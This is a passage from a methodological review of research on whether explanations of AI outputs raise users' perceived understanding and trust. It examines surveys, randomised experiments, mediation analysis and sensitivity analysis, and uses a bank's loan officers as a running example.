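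Rehman did not record which AI system each respondent chose to judge, whether a chatbot, a film recommender or something else. Some of the correlation between understanding and trust could therefore come from differences between products rather than from a psychological process in users. If popular chatbots seem both easier to understand and more trustworthy than obscure forecasting tools, the two ratings will be correlated across the sample. People also tend to stop using systems they distrust, and three quarters of the sample used AI frequently or very frequently, so the survey probably missed many cases where an explanation put someone off.

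The path from explainability to understanding also varied widely with users' self-rated AI literacy. It was 0.541 for people one standard deviation above the mean and 0.156 for people one standard deviation below it. The indirect effects on trust for the same two groups were 0.210 and 0.061. If the pattern is causal, explanations are least effective for users with the least knowledge of AI, although Rehman's literacy scale partly measures confidence in using AI tools.

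Rehman also tested how well the model predicted the answers of people left out of the estimation. It scored 0.467 for trust but only 0.102 for reliance, where zero is no better than guessing the average. Rehman suggests that habit, task demands, perceived risk and organisational norms probably also matter for reliance.

### Other surveys and a pooled correlation

In other recent surveys, trust, usefulness and a sense of understanding are also associated with intention to use, but the strongest predictor varies. *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (2025) reports a survey of 365 people about generative AI assistants. Perceived transparency, the sense that one can follow an assistant's reasoning, steps and sources, was the strongest predictor of intention, and it influenced intention at least partly through trust. Usefulness was a weaker predictor, and perceived risk did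 not predict intention.

*User Acceptance of Explainable AI* (Wyrembeck, 2025) combined Shin's model with Davis's Technology Acceptance Model in a survey about a credit decision, a situation much like the loan officer's. The two classic beliefs, usefulness and ease of use, had little influence on intention to use, and less than other factors did. This is a bachelor's thesis and deserves less weight than the journal articles, but its result contradicts the maintenance survey, where expected performance was among the strongest predictors.

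Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023), in *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors*, showed 1,052 people the output of a detector that explains its verdicts. (This is Jieun Shin, not the author of the 2021 model.) Trust was the strongest predictor of intention to use the tool in their regressions, whereas the direct path from trust to intention in the maintenance survey was close to zero. The difference may be partly due to how Shin and Chan-Olmsted define trust. Their definition includes a willingness to act on the information provided, which is already close to an intention to use the tool. The maintenance model also included attitude and performance expectancy, which could explain some of the same variation in intention as trust.

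The Dutch survey by Westerbeek and colleagues, which did not study explanations, shows that a statistically significant effect can be very small. Self-rated AI literacy predicted the belief that automated decisions in healthcare would be helpful, with a path coefficient of 0.047. With nearly 4,000 respondents this was significant, but it explains only about 0.2% of the variance. People more familiar with AI saw automated decisions as both more helpful and more risky, so knowing more about a technology may make opinions of it more positive in some ways and more negative in others.

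Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 percent interval from 0.174 to 0.218, though they give the average as 0.194 elsewhere in the paper. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. It is weak by their own cut-offs, which class correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. A correlation of this size accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in trust.

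The narrow interval applies to the average correlation, but results differed a great deal between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance between the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. This fits the observation in their earlier essay that many studies found no gain in trust.

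Some details of the meta-analysis are hard to interpret. Atf and Lewis excluded studies without the necessary statistics, yet they report that 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They also pool studies that showed people different explanations with studies that asked people how explainable a system seemed, and give no separate results for the two groups. The pooled correlation is between explainability and trust, so it bears on the total effect, c, but not on whether perceived understanding mediates that effect.

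Rehman's correlation between explainability and trust, 0.527, is far above the pooled average and above the plausible range for a new study. One reason may be that Rehman's model starts with perceived explainability rather than an actual explanation. *Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* cites an experiment by Hamm and colleagues in which adding explanations raised perceived explainability only weakly, although perceived explainability strongly predicted trust. A bank that used the survey model to estimate the benefit of adding an explanation panel could therefore greatly overestimate it.

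### When one questionnaire supplies every answer

Common method variance may also explain high correlations in surveys. Some people agree with most statements, and others like their chosen system and rate it highly on everything. Either habit makes scores rise together, even if understanding has no effect on trust.

Suppose two scales measure unrelated things, but respondents' general tendency to agree accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each. The scales will then correlate at 0.20, about the size of the pooled correlation between explainability and trust.

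The usual defence uses *variance inflation factors*. The researcher regresses each construct on all the others and computes:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the construct's variance that the other constructs explain. If every factor is below 3.3, many researchers conclude that common method bias is not a problem. Wanner and colleagues found that all their values were below that limit and wrote that "no common method bias was detected". Rehman's values ranged from 1.61 to 2.82.

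A variance inflation factor of 3.3 corresponds to an R² of 0.70, so a construct can pass even when the other scales explain more than two thirds of its variance. The formula also cannot distinguish variance the scales share because their constructs are related from variance they share because of response habits.

The test can miss a large bias. In an extreme case, if eight scales, the number in Rehman's survey, measured unrelated things but a tendency to agree supplied half the variance of every score, each pair of scales would correlate at 0.5. A researcher could then draw almost any chain of arrows through them and find significant paths, yet each variance inflation factor would be only 1.78. The correlations could rise to about 0.73, entirely because of this tendency, before any scale failed the test. Failing would not prove bias either, because constructs that really are closely related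 also produce high values.

Rehman's correlations provide some evidence against the extreme case. A habit that raised all ratings equally would raise all the correlations, but explainability and reliance, both ratings of the respondent's chosen system, correlate at only 0.221. If response habits caused that entire correlation, and affected understanding and trust equally, the correlation between understanding and trust would fall from 0.582 to (0.582 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or 0.46, which is still well above zero. This calculation would miss a bias that affects understanding and trust more than reliance, such as feeling generally competent with one's favourite tool.

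Rehman accepts that the test cannot rule out common method variance and recommends collecting predictors and outcomes at different times or from different sources. For example, a bank could survey officers about their understanding in March and use the tool's logs to measure how much they use it in April. An officer's habit of ticking "agree" would then not affect the usage data.

### From intention to actual use

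Most of these surveys measure only what people say they would do. Wanner and colleagues' respondents agreed or disagreed that they would intend, predict or plan to use a system "if this system was available to me". The system was not available to them, so their answers could not be compared with actual use. Wanner and colleagues define intention as willingness to take the system's advice, since employers can make use compulsory, but all three items are about using the system. An employee who planned to use the system every day but overrule it whenever it recommended a shutdown could honestly agree with all three.

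Rehman asked about reliance instead, but this too was self-reported. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey on the use of language models for emotional support, has "actual system use" as its outcome. Trust predicted use with a path coefficient of 0.348, and perceived benefits with one of 0.476. The strength of this evidence depends on how use was measured. Usage logs would avoid the shared-method problems that arise when the same questionnaire also asks about past use. Past use may also have produced the trust.

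The older research on workplace software is still the best guide to the size of the gap between intention and use. Venkatesh and colleagues could explain 35 to 39 percent of the variance in use, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6. That figure overstates how well intention alone predicts use, because people's sense of control over using the system also contributed to it.

In the maintenance survey, the direct and indirect effects of expected understanding on intention add up to 0.43. As a rough upper estimate, the effect on use would be about 0.43 × 0.6, or 0.26, if intention converted into use as well as it did for Venkatesh and colleagues. But their participants were employees with real software in front of them, and people on a survey platform who imagine a conveyor belt may know much less about what they would do.

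## Experiments that vary the explanation

In a survey, people who think a system explains itself well may also enjoy it more or have chosen a better product. An experimenter can control for these differences by randomly assigning who sees an explanation, so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they saw. Differences between the groups' ratings of understanding (path *a*) and trust (the total effect, *c*) are then effects of the explanation.

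Randomly assigning the explanation does not show that path *b*, from perceived understanding to trust, is causal. If a bank gives the panel to a random half of its loan officers, it has not randomly assigned which of them feel that they understand the model. Those who do may be more confident people, or may simply like the panel, and either could also raise their trust. The evidence for the indirect effect, *a* times *b*, is therefore partly experimental and partly correlational, and researchers need other designs to test path *b*.

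### Adding a written explanation to a chart

Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people through Prolific in August 2026 and showed them seven charts, each explaining a different model. The models classified people's occupations from their biographies, estimated the risk of loan default, heart attack or death, forecast bike rentals, predicted manufacturing quality and detected faulty circuit boards. Participants went through the charts twice, once with a written explanation for each and once without. A random half saw the plain charts first.

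GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that can read images, wrote the texts from the charts and a description of each model. The prompt specified six parts: the model's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an analogy and the practical implication. A chart is already an explanation, so the experiment estimates what text adds to one. A bank whose officers see flags with no explanation could not use the result to predict how much a first explanation would help them.

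With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on the five-point scale, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both averages rose in all seven scenarios, though the gain in trust was not significant for the occupation model. Understanding ratings rose for 56 percent of participants and fell for 26 percent, while trust ratings rose for 56 percent and fell for 20 percent. The median change on each measure was 0.14, equivalent to a one-point increase in one of the seven scenarios.

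For the mediation analysis, Truss and colleagues calculated how much each person's average ratings changed when the text was present, and fitted a regression of this form:

change in trust = c′ + b × (change in understanding) + error

They also adjusted for how highly each person rated their understanding in general, which made almost no difference. The estimates were *a* = 0.351, *b* = 0.682 and c′ = 0.016, where c′ is the expected gain in trust for someone whose understanding rating did not change. The indirect effect was 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239 (95 percent bootstrap interval 0.115 to 0.380), or 94 percent of the total effect of 0.255. The direct effect, c′, was not distinguishable from zero.

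Comparing each participant's ratings with and without the text improves on a survey, because a habit of agreeing with everything affects both sets of ratings and mostly cancels out. But participants who found the texts pleasant might have raised their ratings of both understanding and trust for that reason. The published figures imply that the changes in understanding and trust correlated at about 0.77. This could mean that trust depends heavily on feeling that one understands, or that both ratings reflected the same general reaction to the text.

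Results were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people, tested in October 2025 with the same charts and questions but texts by the older model GPT-4o.

| Data | Gain in understanding | Gain in trust | *b* | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 participants | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.016 |
| The 75 who passed every attention check | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.790 | −0.019 |
| First pass through the charts only | 0.35 | 0.10 (not significant) | – | – |
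| Earlier sample of 63 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.587 | 0.045 |

### Carelessness, comparison and reading time

Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention checks. Most of the failures involved one question, whether 2010 came after 1990, which 41 people got wrong. Truss and colleagues suspect the question was faulty, partly because 27 of those 41 passed both other checks. They had decided in advance to keep everyone in the main analysis. The effects were slightly larger among the 75 who passed every check than in the full sample, so careless answers probably did not create the result.

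A more important limitation is that everyone saw both versions. People who saw the same charts again, now with text, could guess what the researchers hoped to find and rate the second version against the first. Truss and colleagues therefore also compared only the first round of ratings, when 64 people had seen only plain charts and 64 had seen only charts with text. The gap in understanding was 0.35, the same as before, but the gap in trust was only 0.095, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.315.

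Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to lower precision, because this comparison discards half the data. That is only part of the reason, because the estimate also shrank. With a standard error of 0.112, a gap of 0.256 would still have been significant.

The overall effect is the average of the gaps in the two passes, so the gap in trust during the second pass must have been about 2 × 0.255 − 0.095, or 0.42. For understanding, the same calculation gives 0.35 in both passes. Perhaps the text affects trust mainly when people can compare charts with and without it. Or the group that started with plain charts may have been more trusting to begin with, which would narrow the first gap and widen the second by the same amount. With 64 people in each group, such a difference could easily arise by chance.

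Most users of a real tool see only one version of it, so the first pass is closest to their situation. Its results support path *a* well but leave the total effect on trust uncertain.

Participants also seem to have read little of the text. The median time on a page was 21.4 seconds without the text and 22.7 seconds with it, and in the main statistical model the increase was about 5 percent and not significant. The text for the circuit board chart has about 200 words, which would take roughly 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. But the median time for that scenario fell from 16.0 seconds without the text to 14.8 seconds with it, so at least half the participants cannot have read the whole text. That scenario also had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points.

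Participants may have skimmed the text until they found the one sentence they needed, which explained that yellow marks the parts of the board that influenced the model most. Or a tidy block of text may have made them feel they understood the chart, whether or not they read the text. In the earlier sample, the text nearly doubled the median time on the page, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, but the gains in understanding and trust were only a little larger. Page time is a rough measure because it includes the time people took to give their ratings. Truss and colleagues had decided beforehand not to use it as a measure of mental effort.

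Some of the texts contained promotion as well as explanation. The prompt included instructions for the language model to mention any relevant accuracy improvements and to end with how the chart helps real users. Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, two favourable and one unfavourable. According to the circuit board text, heatmaps like this one had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. A reader could reasonably trust the system more because of that figure without learning anything about how the system works.

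When Truss and colleagues left out the two scenarios with favourable figures, the gain in trust fell from 0.26 to 0.21 and the gain in understanding from 0.35 to 0.31. Most of the effect therefore remains without explicit advertising. But the other texts came from the same prompt, which also asked the language model to present each chart as a decision support tool. A better comparison would have been a text of the same length and polish that promoted the model without explaining it.

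### When an explanation barely changes the ratings

*Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023) compared giving an explanation with giving none, on a task that had right answers. Participants looked at 20 pairs of signatures and decided whether the second in each pair was a forgery. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, which was correct for 16 of the pairs. A randomly chosen group also saw coloured pixels, red where the second signature differed from the first and green where it matched, and could adjust the sensitivity of the colouring with a slider.

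The colours had little effect on how explainable people found the dashboard. Hamm and colleagues measured perceived explainability with five items, although most of these are about understanding, for instance whether the dashboard's "inner workings" were easy to understand. After they dropped one negatively worded item to improve reliability, the group with colours averaged 4.58 on a seven-point scale and the control group 4.24, a non-significant difference. The groups differed significantly on only one item, the statement that the dashboard made its reasoning process clear, which averaged 4.65 with the colours and 3.74 without them (p = 0.03).

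Hamm and colleagues then used that item alone, arguing that the others concerned the dashboard as a whole rather than a particular verdict. The argument is sensible, but they made it after seeing which item showed an effect. A standard correction for testing five items would raise the p-value from 0.03 to about 0.15. The items closest to perceived understanding showed no detectable effect.

Hamm and colleagues also weakened the randomisation by excluding 27 of the 67 people in the explanation group for using the slider fewer than five times over the whole experiment. The 39 people in the control group had no slider, so none could be excluded for ignoring it. The 40 people left in the explanation group were presumably more curious or diligent, which should have favoured the explanation. Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use or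 the number of correct answers. They did differ in how long they took, which Hamm and colleagues interpret as the explanation saving time, but the exclusions make that hard to judge too.

The correlations seem to fit the chain much better. Across both groups, people who rated the dashboard's reasoning as clearer also found the dashboard more useful and trusted it more. The clarity rating accounted for 19 percent of the variance in usefulness and 13 percent in trust (correlations of about 0.44 and 0.36). This rating was unrelated to how many signatures people judged correctly.

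From these results, Hamm and colleagues conclude that explanations increase perceived usefulness and ease of use, and they advise managers to introduce them. Their randomised comparison does not support this, because the people who saw the explanation did not find the system more useful or easier to use. When a paper reports an experiment, it helps to check whether its main claim comes from the difference between the groups or from correlations among the participants' ratings.

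The lack of an effect on trust doesn't refute the chain either. Being in the explanation group correlated at about 0.25 with the rating for clear reasoning, and that rating correlated at 0.36 with trust. Multiplying the two correlations gives an expected correlation of 0.09 between the explanation and trust. Hamm and colleagues analysed data from 79 people, but an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small requires nearly 1,000.

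Their follow-up analysis suggests that the correlations may be high partly because people who enjoy using the dashboard say both that its reasoning is clear and that they trust it. People who enjoyed it more rated its reasoning as clearer, and enjoyment accounted for slightly more of the variance in those ratings than the explanation did (11 percent against 9 percent).

### More detail, shown automatically or on request

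In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues asked how much an explanation should contain. They built websites for fictitious companies and randomly assigned visitors to a short or a long explanation of an AI recommendation. The first experiment, with 249 people, compared explanations of 55 and 120 words for health and nutrition plans. The second, with 235 people, compared explanations of 53 and 398 words for car insurance. The short versions named the factors behind the recommendation, and the long ones also explained how the system calculated it.

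The researchers expected the short explanations to do better, because too much information can overwhelm non-experts. In both experiments, people with the long explanation reported better understanding, but the difference was modest. In the first experiment, the 95 percent interval for the effect started at zero. In the second, an explanation more than seven times as long raised average reported understanding from 3.62 to 3.88 on a five-point scale.

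Even that gain depended on how the website displayed the explanation. Half the visitors in the insurance experiment saw it automatically, and the figures above are theirs. The other half had to click a button to read it, and their average understanding was 3.64 with the short version and 3.59 with the long one. Nizette and colleagues suggest that having to manage the information added to visitors' mental load. A simpler possibility is that some visitors never clicked. In the signature experiment, two fifths of the people who had a slider hardly touched it, so if a bank puts its panel behind a "show reasons" button, many officers might never see it.

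Every group in these experiments received an explanation, so the results can show whether more detail helps, but not whether an explanation is better than none.

### Assurance, perceived competence and other routes to trust

Nizette and colleagues measured a second possible mediator, *perceived assurance*, roughly the feeling that the company has addressed concerns about privacy, security and honest dealing. They also split trust into the beliefs that the system is competent, that it acts in the customer's interest and that it has integrity. Most of these beliefs were much more closely linked to assurance than to understanding.

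| From | To | Health plans | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Competence | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Perceived understanding | Customer's interest | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Perceived understanding | Integrity | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Perceived assurance | Competence | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Perceived assurance | Customer's interest | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Perceived assurance | Integrity | 0.55 | 0.26 |

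The paths for car insurance show how the effect of detail divides. When the website displayed the explanation automatically, the path from detail to understanding was 0.45 and the path from detail to assurance was 0.52. Understanding also had a path of 0.43 to assurance. Multiplying along each route from detail to perceived competence gives:

- through understanding alone: 0.45 × 0.18 = 0.08
- through understanding and then assurance: 0.45 × 0.43 × 0.58 = 0.11
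- through assurance alone: 0.52 × 0.58 = 0.30

About three fifths of the estimated effect did not involve perceived understanding. This fits the idea that an explanation can build trust by making a system seem open.

This estimate depends on assurance and trust being separate, which is debatable. Nizette and colleagues introduce trust as resting on a feeling of "confidence or assurance". The scales passed the Fornell-Larcker test, but that test cannot settle whether one concept is part of the other, a problem that also applies to understanding in Madsen and Gregor's trust scale. The estimate also assumes that understanding leads to assurance rather than the reverse.

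Perceived competence was in turn the best predictor of whether people would accept the service, with path coefficients of 0.53 and 0.58. Perceived integrity was a weaker predictor (0.27 and 0.20), and the belief that the system acts in the customer's interest did not predict acceptance. As in the maintenance survey by Wanner and colleagues, people were more willing to use a system they thought performed well.

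A 2025 study of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to test next when tests are slow or expensive, gives clearer evidence that trust can rise without a greater feeling of understanding. Explanations raised participants' overall trust but not their scores on the Understanding/Predictability subscale. If the subscale worked as intended, the extra trust did not come from a feeling of understanding. But because the subscale measures both together, a drop in predictability could have hidden a gain in understanding.

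In another experiment, described in a review by Hamm and colleagues, van der Waa and colleagues tested rules and examples from past cases as explanations for advice on insulin doses. Both made the advice more persuasive, but only the rules improved people's understanding of the system.

Truss and colleagues measured only one mediator, so these results make the near-zero direct effect in their experiment harder to interpret. If a text reassures people, and those people also tend to say they understand the model, the estimated effect of understanding will include trust that came from reassurance. A c′ of 0.016 therefore means only that nearly all of the gain in trust went along with a gain in perceived understanding. Anyone repeating the experiment could also measure assurance and perceived competence to see how much of *b* remains.

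### Which links are weak, and for whom

People who feel they understand a system, or who think it explains itself well, nearly always report more trust in it. The association ranges from path coefficients of about 0.1 to 0.2, in models that also include assurance, to a correlation of 0.77 between changes in the two ratings. None of the experimenters randomised these perceptions.

Path *a* has the best experimental support, but the size of the effect depends on the type of explanation. Plain-language text raised perceived understanding by about a third of a point, while coloured pixels hardly affected it. One reason may be that readers can learn from text how to interpret what they see. A loan officer who doesn't know what a red pixel or a long bar means may not feel that seeing it improves their understanding. Extra detail helped only when people did not have to ask for it.

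The total effect on trust is the least certain of the three. Truss and colleagues found it clearly only when people could compare both versions, and Hamm and colleagues did not find it. The earlier experiments that Hamm and colleagues review also had mixed results. Meske and Bunde, with 550 participants, found that explaining a hate-speech detector made it seem more trustworthy and made people more willing to use it. Schrills and Franke, with 83 participants, found that explanations made a system's workings easier to observe but did not make the system seem more trustworthy.

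In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the texts improved both understanding and trust more for people who seldom used XAI tools. People who gave low ratings without the text gained the most, partly because someone who already answers 5 out of 5 cannot go any higher. Understanding also improved most for the two charts that people found hardest to follow.

This seems to conflict with Rehman's survey, where explainability and understanding were more closely linked among people with high AI literacy. Both findings could hold if general familiarity with AI and familiarity with explanation charts have different effects. Truss and colleagues measured both, and found that people who often used AI gained more trust from the texts than people who rarely used it, while people who often used XAI tools gained less. The texts may help most when someone is comfortable with AI but has never learned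 to read explanation charts. An officer who already reads the charts well would need the text less, and one who is new to AI might need a simpler text.

Trust rose by 0.42 points among participants with a master's degree or higher and by 0.16 among those with less education, although the two groups' gains in understanding did not differ significantly. If perceived understanding produced nearly all of the trust, similar gains in understanding should have brought similar gains in trust. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, and the more educated group had only 47 people, so the result may not replicate.

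The measure of experience with XAI tools is also doubtful. Of these 128 people from a general survey platform, 59 percent said they used such tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for specialised software, and some of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. A bank that wanted to know which officers needed a written explanation would do better to ask them to interpret a chart than to ask how often they use XAI.

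## Checking whether perceived understanding causes the trust

To read an indirect effect as causal, a researcher has to assume that people who felt they understood the system and comparable people who didn't do not differ in other, unmeasured ways that affect trust. Statisticians have stated this assumption formally. Randomly assigning the explanation is not enough to justify it, because the feeling of understanding is not itself randomly assigned.

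### The assumption behind an indirect effect

Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, define an indirect effect by comparing what a person would do under different conditions, including some that never occur. For a loan officer, let T be 1 if she sees the explanation panel and 0 if she doesn't. M(t) is the understanding she would report in condition t, and Y(t, m) is the trust she would report in condition t if her understanding were m. Her indirect effect is:

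Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

With t = 1, the first term is the trust she reports after seeing the panel. The second is the trust she would report if she saw the panel but felt she understood the model only as well as she would have without it. Nobody can observe the second term, so researchers estimate it from other officers who saw the panel and reported less understanding. This works only if those officers are like her in everything else that affects trust.

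*Sequential ignorability* is the assumption that they are, once the analysis takes account of X, a set of characteristics recorded before the experiment. It has two parts:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". The first line means that who gets the panel is unrelated to how people would respond to it. The second means that, among officers with the same characteristics and the same version of the screen, how well an officer feels she understands the model is unrelated to how much she would trust it at any given level of perceived understanding. It is as if the feeling of understanding had been assigned at random within each group.

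A bank that randomises who sees the explanation panel doesn't randomise how well people feel they understand. Adjusting for characteristics such as general confidence helps, but these must be recorded before people see the explanation. The analysis must still assume that no other differences between people affect both perceived understanding and trust. Imai and colleagues call this assumption "nonrefutable" because the observed data can't directly test it. If the panel itself changes something that affects both ratings, adding that variable to the regression doesn't generally solve the problem.

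The main example in the paper is a trial with 1,801 unemployed workers. Its designers hoped that job-search workshops would reduce depression by making people more confident about looking for work. The trial randomized who was offered a workshop, but not whose confidence rose. Imai and colleagues think the assumption may well have failed, even after adjusting for earlier depression, education, income and several other characteristics.

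Bullock, Green and Ha are similarly cautious in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010). They expect mediation analyses of non-experimental data to be biased and warn that even experiments cannot overcome some threats that arise mainly in mediation analysis.

In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, everyone rated charts with and without a written explanation, so stable differences between people mostly cancel out. This leaves a weaker version of the assumption, that people whose understanding rose more did not also differ in some other reaction to the text that affects trust. But a text can also change how professional the system looks and how accurate it seems.

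### Three rival accounts of the same ratings

Trust may raise perceived understanding. An officer who has decided that the model is sound may stop looking for gaps in her knowledge of it and report that she understands it. Participants in the experiment rated both their trust and their understanding after each chart, so the timing of the ratings cannot show which changed first.

Swapping the two variables in the analysis gives some idea of how well this account fits. In the published figures, each extra point of trust went with about 0.88 points more understanding. Trust rose by 0.255 points, so a path through trust would account for 0.255 × 0.88, or 0.22, of the 0.351-point gain in understanding. That is 64 percent, compared with 94 percent of the gain in trust when understanding is the mediator. The usual order leaves a smaller share unexplained, but this is weak evidence for it, because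 the text could have raised understanding directly by telling people how to read the chart, while trust raised it further.

The data from the first pass through the charts, when nobody had yet seen both versions, fit the trust-first account less well. Trust rose by only 0.095 points in that pass, too little to have produced most of the gain in understanding, although the estimate is imprecise. Among the 75 people who passed every attention check, trust rose by 0.281 points in the first pass, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

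Another possibility is that a good overall impression raises both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. An officer who sees a tidy, fluent paragraph beside the chart may think better of the whole system and rate it higher on every question. Unlike the usual kind of common method variance, this effect comes from the explanation itself, so comparing people with themselves does not remove it.

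The one relevant measure Truss and colleagues collected was how helpful people found the explanations. People who found them more helpful gave higher ratings of understanding and trust overall (correlations of 0.32 and 0.28), but their ratings did not rise more than other people's when the text was present (−0.01 and 0.10). If the halo came from finding the texts helpful, their ratings should have risen more. The result fits the usual account just as poorly, because people who found a text helpful should then have gained more understanding from it. Perhaps the helpfulness question was too crude to settle either point.

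In the last account, the explanation makes the system seem more accurate, and this raises both trust and perceived understanding. Perceived accuracy might raise perceived understanding because reasons look more convincing when the conclusion seems likely to be right. If the officer believes that the loan model is usually correct, "two missed card payments" may look like *the* reason for a flag, and she may feel that she understands how the model works.

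In Rehman's survey, perceived accuracy predicted trust more strongly than understanding did, and it was also correlated with understanding. The performance figures in some of the experiment's texts cannot fully explain the effect, because most of it remained without them. However, a text can make a model sound accurate without including any figures.

A bank would act differently depending on which of these accounts is correct. If perceived understanding causes trust, the bank should expect a clearer explanation to increase trust. If perceived accuracy causes it, printing the model's test results might increase trust as much, with no explanation. If a good overall impression causes it, better graphic design might be enough.

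### How a shared impression imitates mediation

A few lines of algebra show how closely a halo effect can resemble mediation. Suppose that the text changes each person's overall impression of the system by an amount I. The changes in her ratings of understanding (ΔU) and trust (ΔT) each depend on that impression plus some noise:

ΔU = λ_U × I + noise

ΔT = λ_T × I + separate noise

The loadings, λ_U and λ_T, are how strongly the impression affects each rating. The noise averages zero, and understanding has no effect on trust anywhere in these equations. If the average change in impression is μ and its variance is σ², the average gains are:

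a = λ_U × μ

c = λ_T × μ

A researcher who regresses the change in trust on the change in understanding will get the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the second:

b = λ_U × λ_T × σ² / Var(ΔU)

The share of the total effect that seems to pass through understanding is then:

ab / c = λ_U² × σ² / Var(ΔU)

Both μ and λ_T cancel, leaving the share of the variance in ΔU that comes from the impression. If people's impressions account for 80 percent of the variance in how much their understanding ratings changed, the estimated share of the effect on trust mediated by understanding will also be 80 percent, even though understanding causes none of that effect.

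In the data from Truss and colleagues, the changes in the two ratings correlate at about 0.77. A shared impression would produce that correlation if its share of the variance in one change, multiplied by its share in the other, were 0.77², or about 0.60. In the simplest case, it supplies 77 percent of the variance in each. The apparent direct effect, c′, would then be 23 percent of the total effect of 0.255, or about 0.06. Truss and colleagues estimated c′ at 0.016, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.104, so 0.06 fits their data.

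The impression would also reproduce the point estimates exactly if it accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the understanding changes and 64 percent in the trust changes. For a total effect of 0.255, every split between the two ratings that gives the right correlation implies a direct effect (c′) between zero and about 0.10, which is inside the reported interval. The near-zero direct effect therefore could not have ruled out a shared impression.

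Answers to single questions are noisy, which makes it hard for an impression to supply 94 percent of the variance in one of them. This is a reasonable objection to the exact fit, though less so to the even split, and it also applies to the usual account. Suppose that a real gain in the feeling of understanding causes all of the gain in trust, and that people report the feeling with some random error. The share that appears to be mediated then equals the reliability of the measured changes in understanding, so an estimate of 94 percent also requires almost error-free answers.

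The two accounts give the same results because their equations are the same. Each contains one hidden quantity that raises both ratings, and they differ only in whether that quantity is called "the feeling of understanding" or "a good impression". More participants would make the estimates more precise but would not show which name is right.

### How large a hidden correlation would erase the effect?

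Nobody can test the second part of sequential ignorability directly, so Imai and colleagues recommend asking how badly that assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. They consider a mediation analysis incomplete without this *sensitivity analysis*.

The analysis uses a correlation, ρ, between two kinds of leftover variation: differences in understanding that the explanation does not account for, and differences in trust that neither the explanation nor understanding accounts for. Under sequential ignorability ρ is zero. If something unmeasured raises both ratings, ρ is positive and the ordinary estimate of *b* is too high. For any assumed value of ρ, the corrected indirect effect is:

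a × (s_T / s_U) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

Here r is the correlation between understanding and trust after removing the average effect of the explanation, and s_U and s_T are their standard deviations. If the hidden correlation ρ equals r, the bracket is zero and so is the effect.

Imai and colleagues derived the formula for experiments that compare separate groups, but in a simple linear model the same algebra works for changes within people. With the figures from Truss and colleagues, it gives:

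| Assumed hidden correlation | Indirect effect on trust | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 49% |
| 0.77 | 0 | 0% |

A hidden correlation of 0.77 seems large. In the job-search trial, the small indirect effect on depression disappears at a correlation of about −0.17 or −0.25, depending on whether it is calculated for people who were offered the workshop or those who were not. (The signs are negative because the effect is a reduction.) In a companion paper, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto analyse an experiment on how the framing of a news story changes readers' tolerance of a Ku Klux Klan rally. The estimated effect through readers' concern for public order disappears only when the hidden correlation reaches −0.68, and they call this result relatively robust. By the same standard, the result for explanations would be even more robust.

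That comparison is misleading when people give two similar ratings one after the other. A strong halo makes the ratings correlate highly, which raises r and with it the hidden correlation needed to erase the effect, so the result looks more robust the more a shared impression contaminates the answers. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that ρ² is the product of the shares of leftover variance that the unmeasured variable explains in the mediator and in the outcome. With the even split above, a ρ of 0.77 means that the impression explains 77 percent of the leftover variance in each.

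They also prove that, in this kind of linear model, the data contain no information about ρ. Its likely size has to be estimated from other evidence, such as an experiment that measures how much a better-looking page raises unrelated ratings. Their method formally covers only unmeasured variables that precede the explanation. An impression created by the text comes afterwards, so the table's figures for that case depend on the simple linear model being right.

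### What a consistent indirect effect rules out

Truss and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the indirect effect "does not by itself establish a causal mechanism", and point out that the mediated share follows from c = c′ + a × b by construction and is not separate evidence. Elsewhere they are less careful, describing the explanations as raising trust "predominantly by way of" understanding.

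Their analysis was still worth doing, because the result could have contradicted their hypothesis. Truss and colleagues found a large *b* and a small c′ in both of their samples. If the text had instead raised trust without making people feel that they understood the system, as a badge reading "approved by head office" might, changes in trust would have been mostly unrelated to changes in perceived understanding. *b* would then have been close to zero, and c′ would have accounted for nearly all of the effect. Something like this seems to have happened in the study of Bayesian optimisation, where explanations raised trust but not scores for understanding and predictability.

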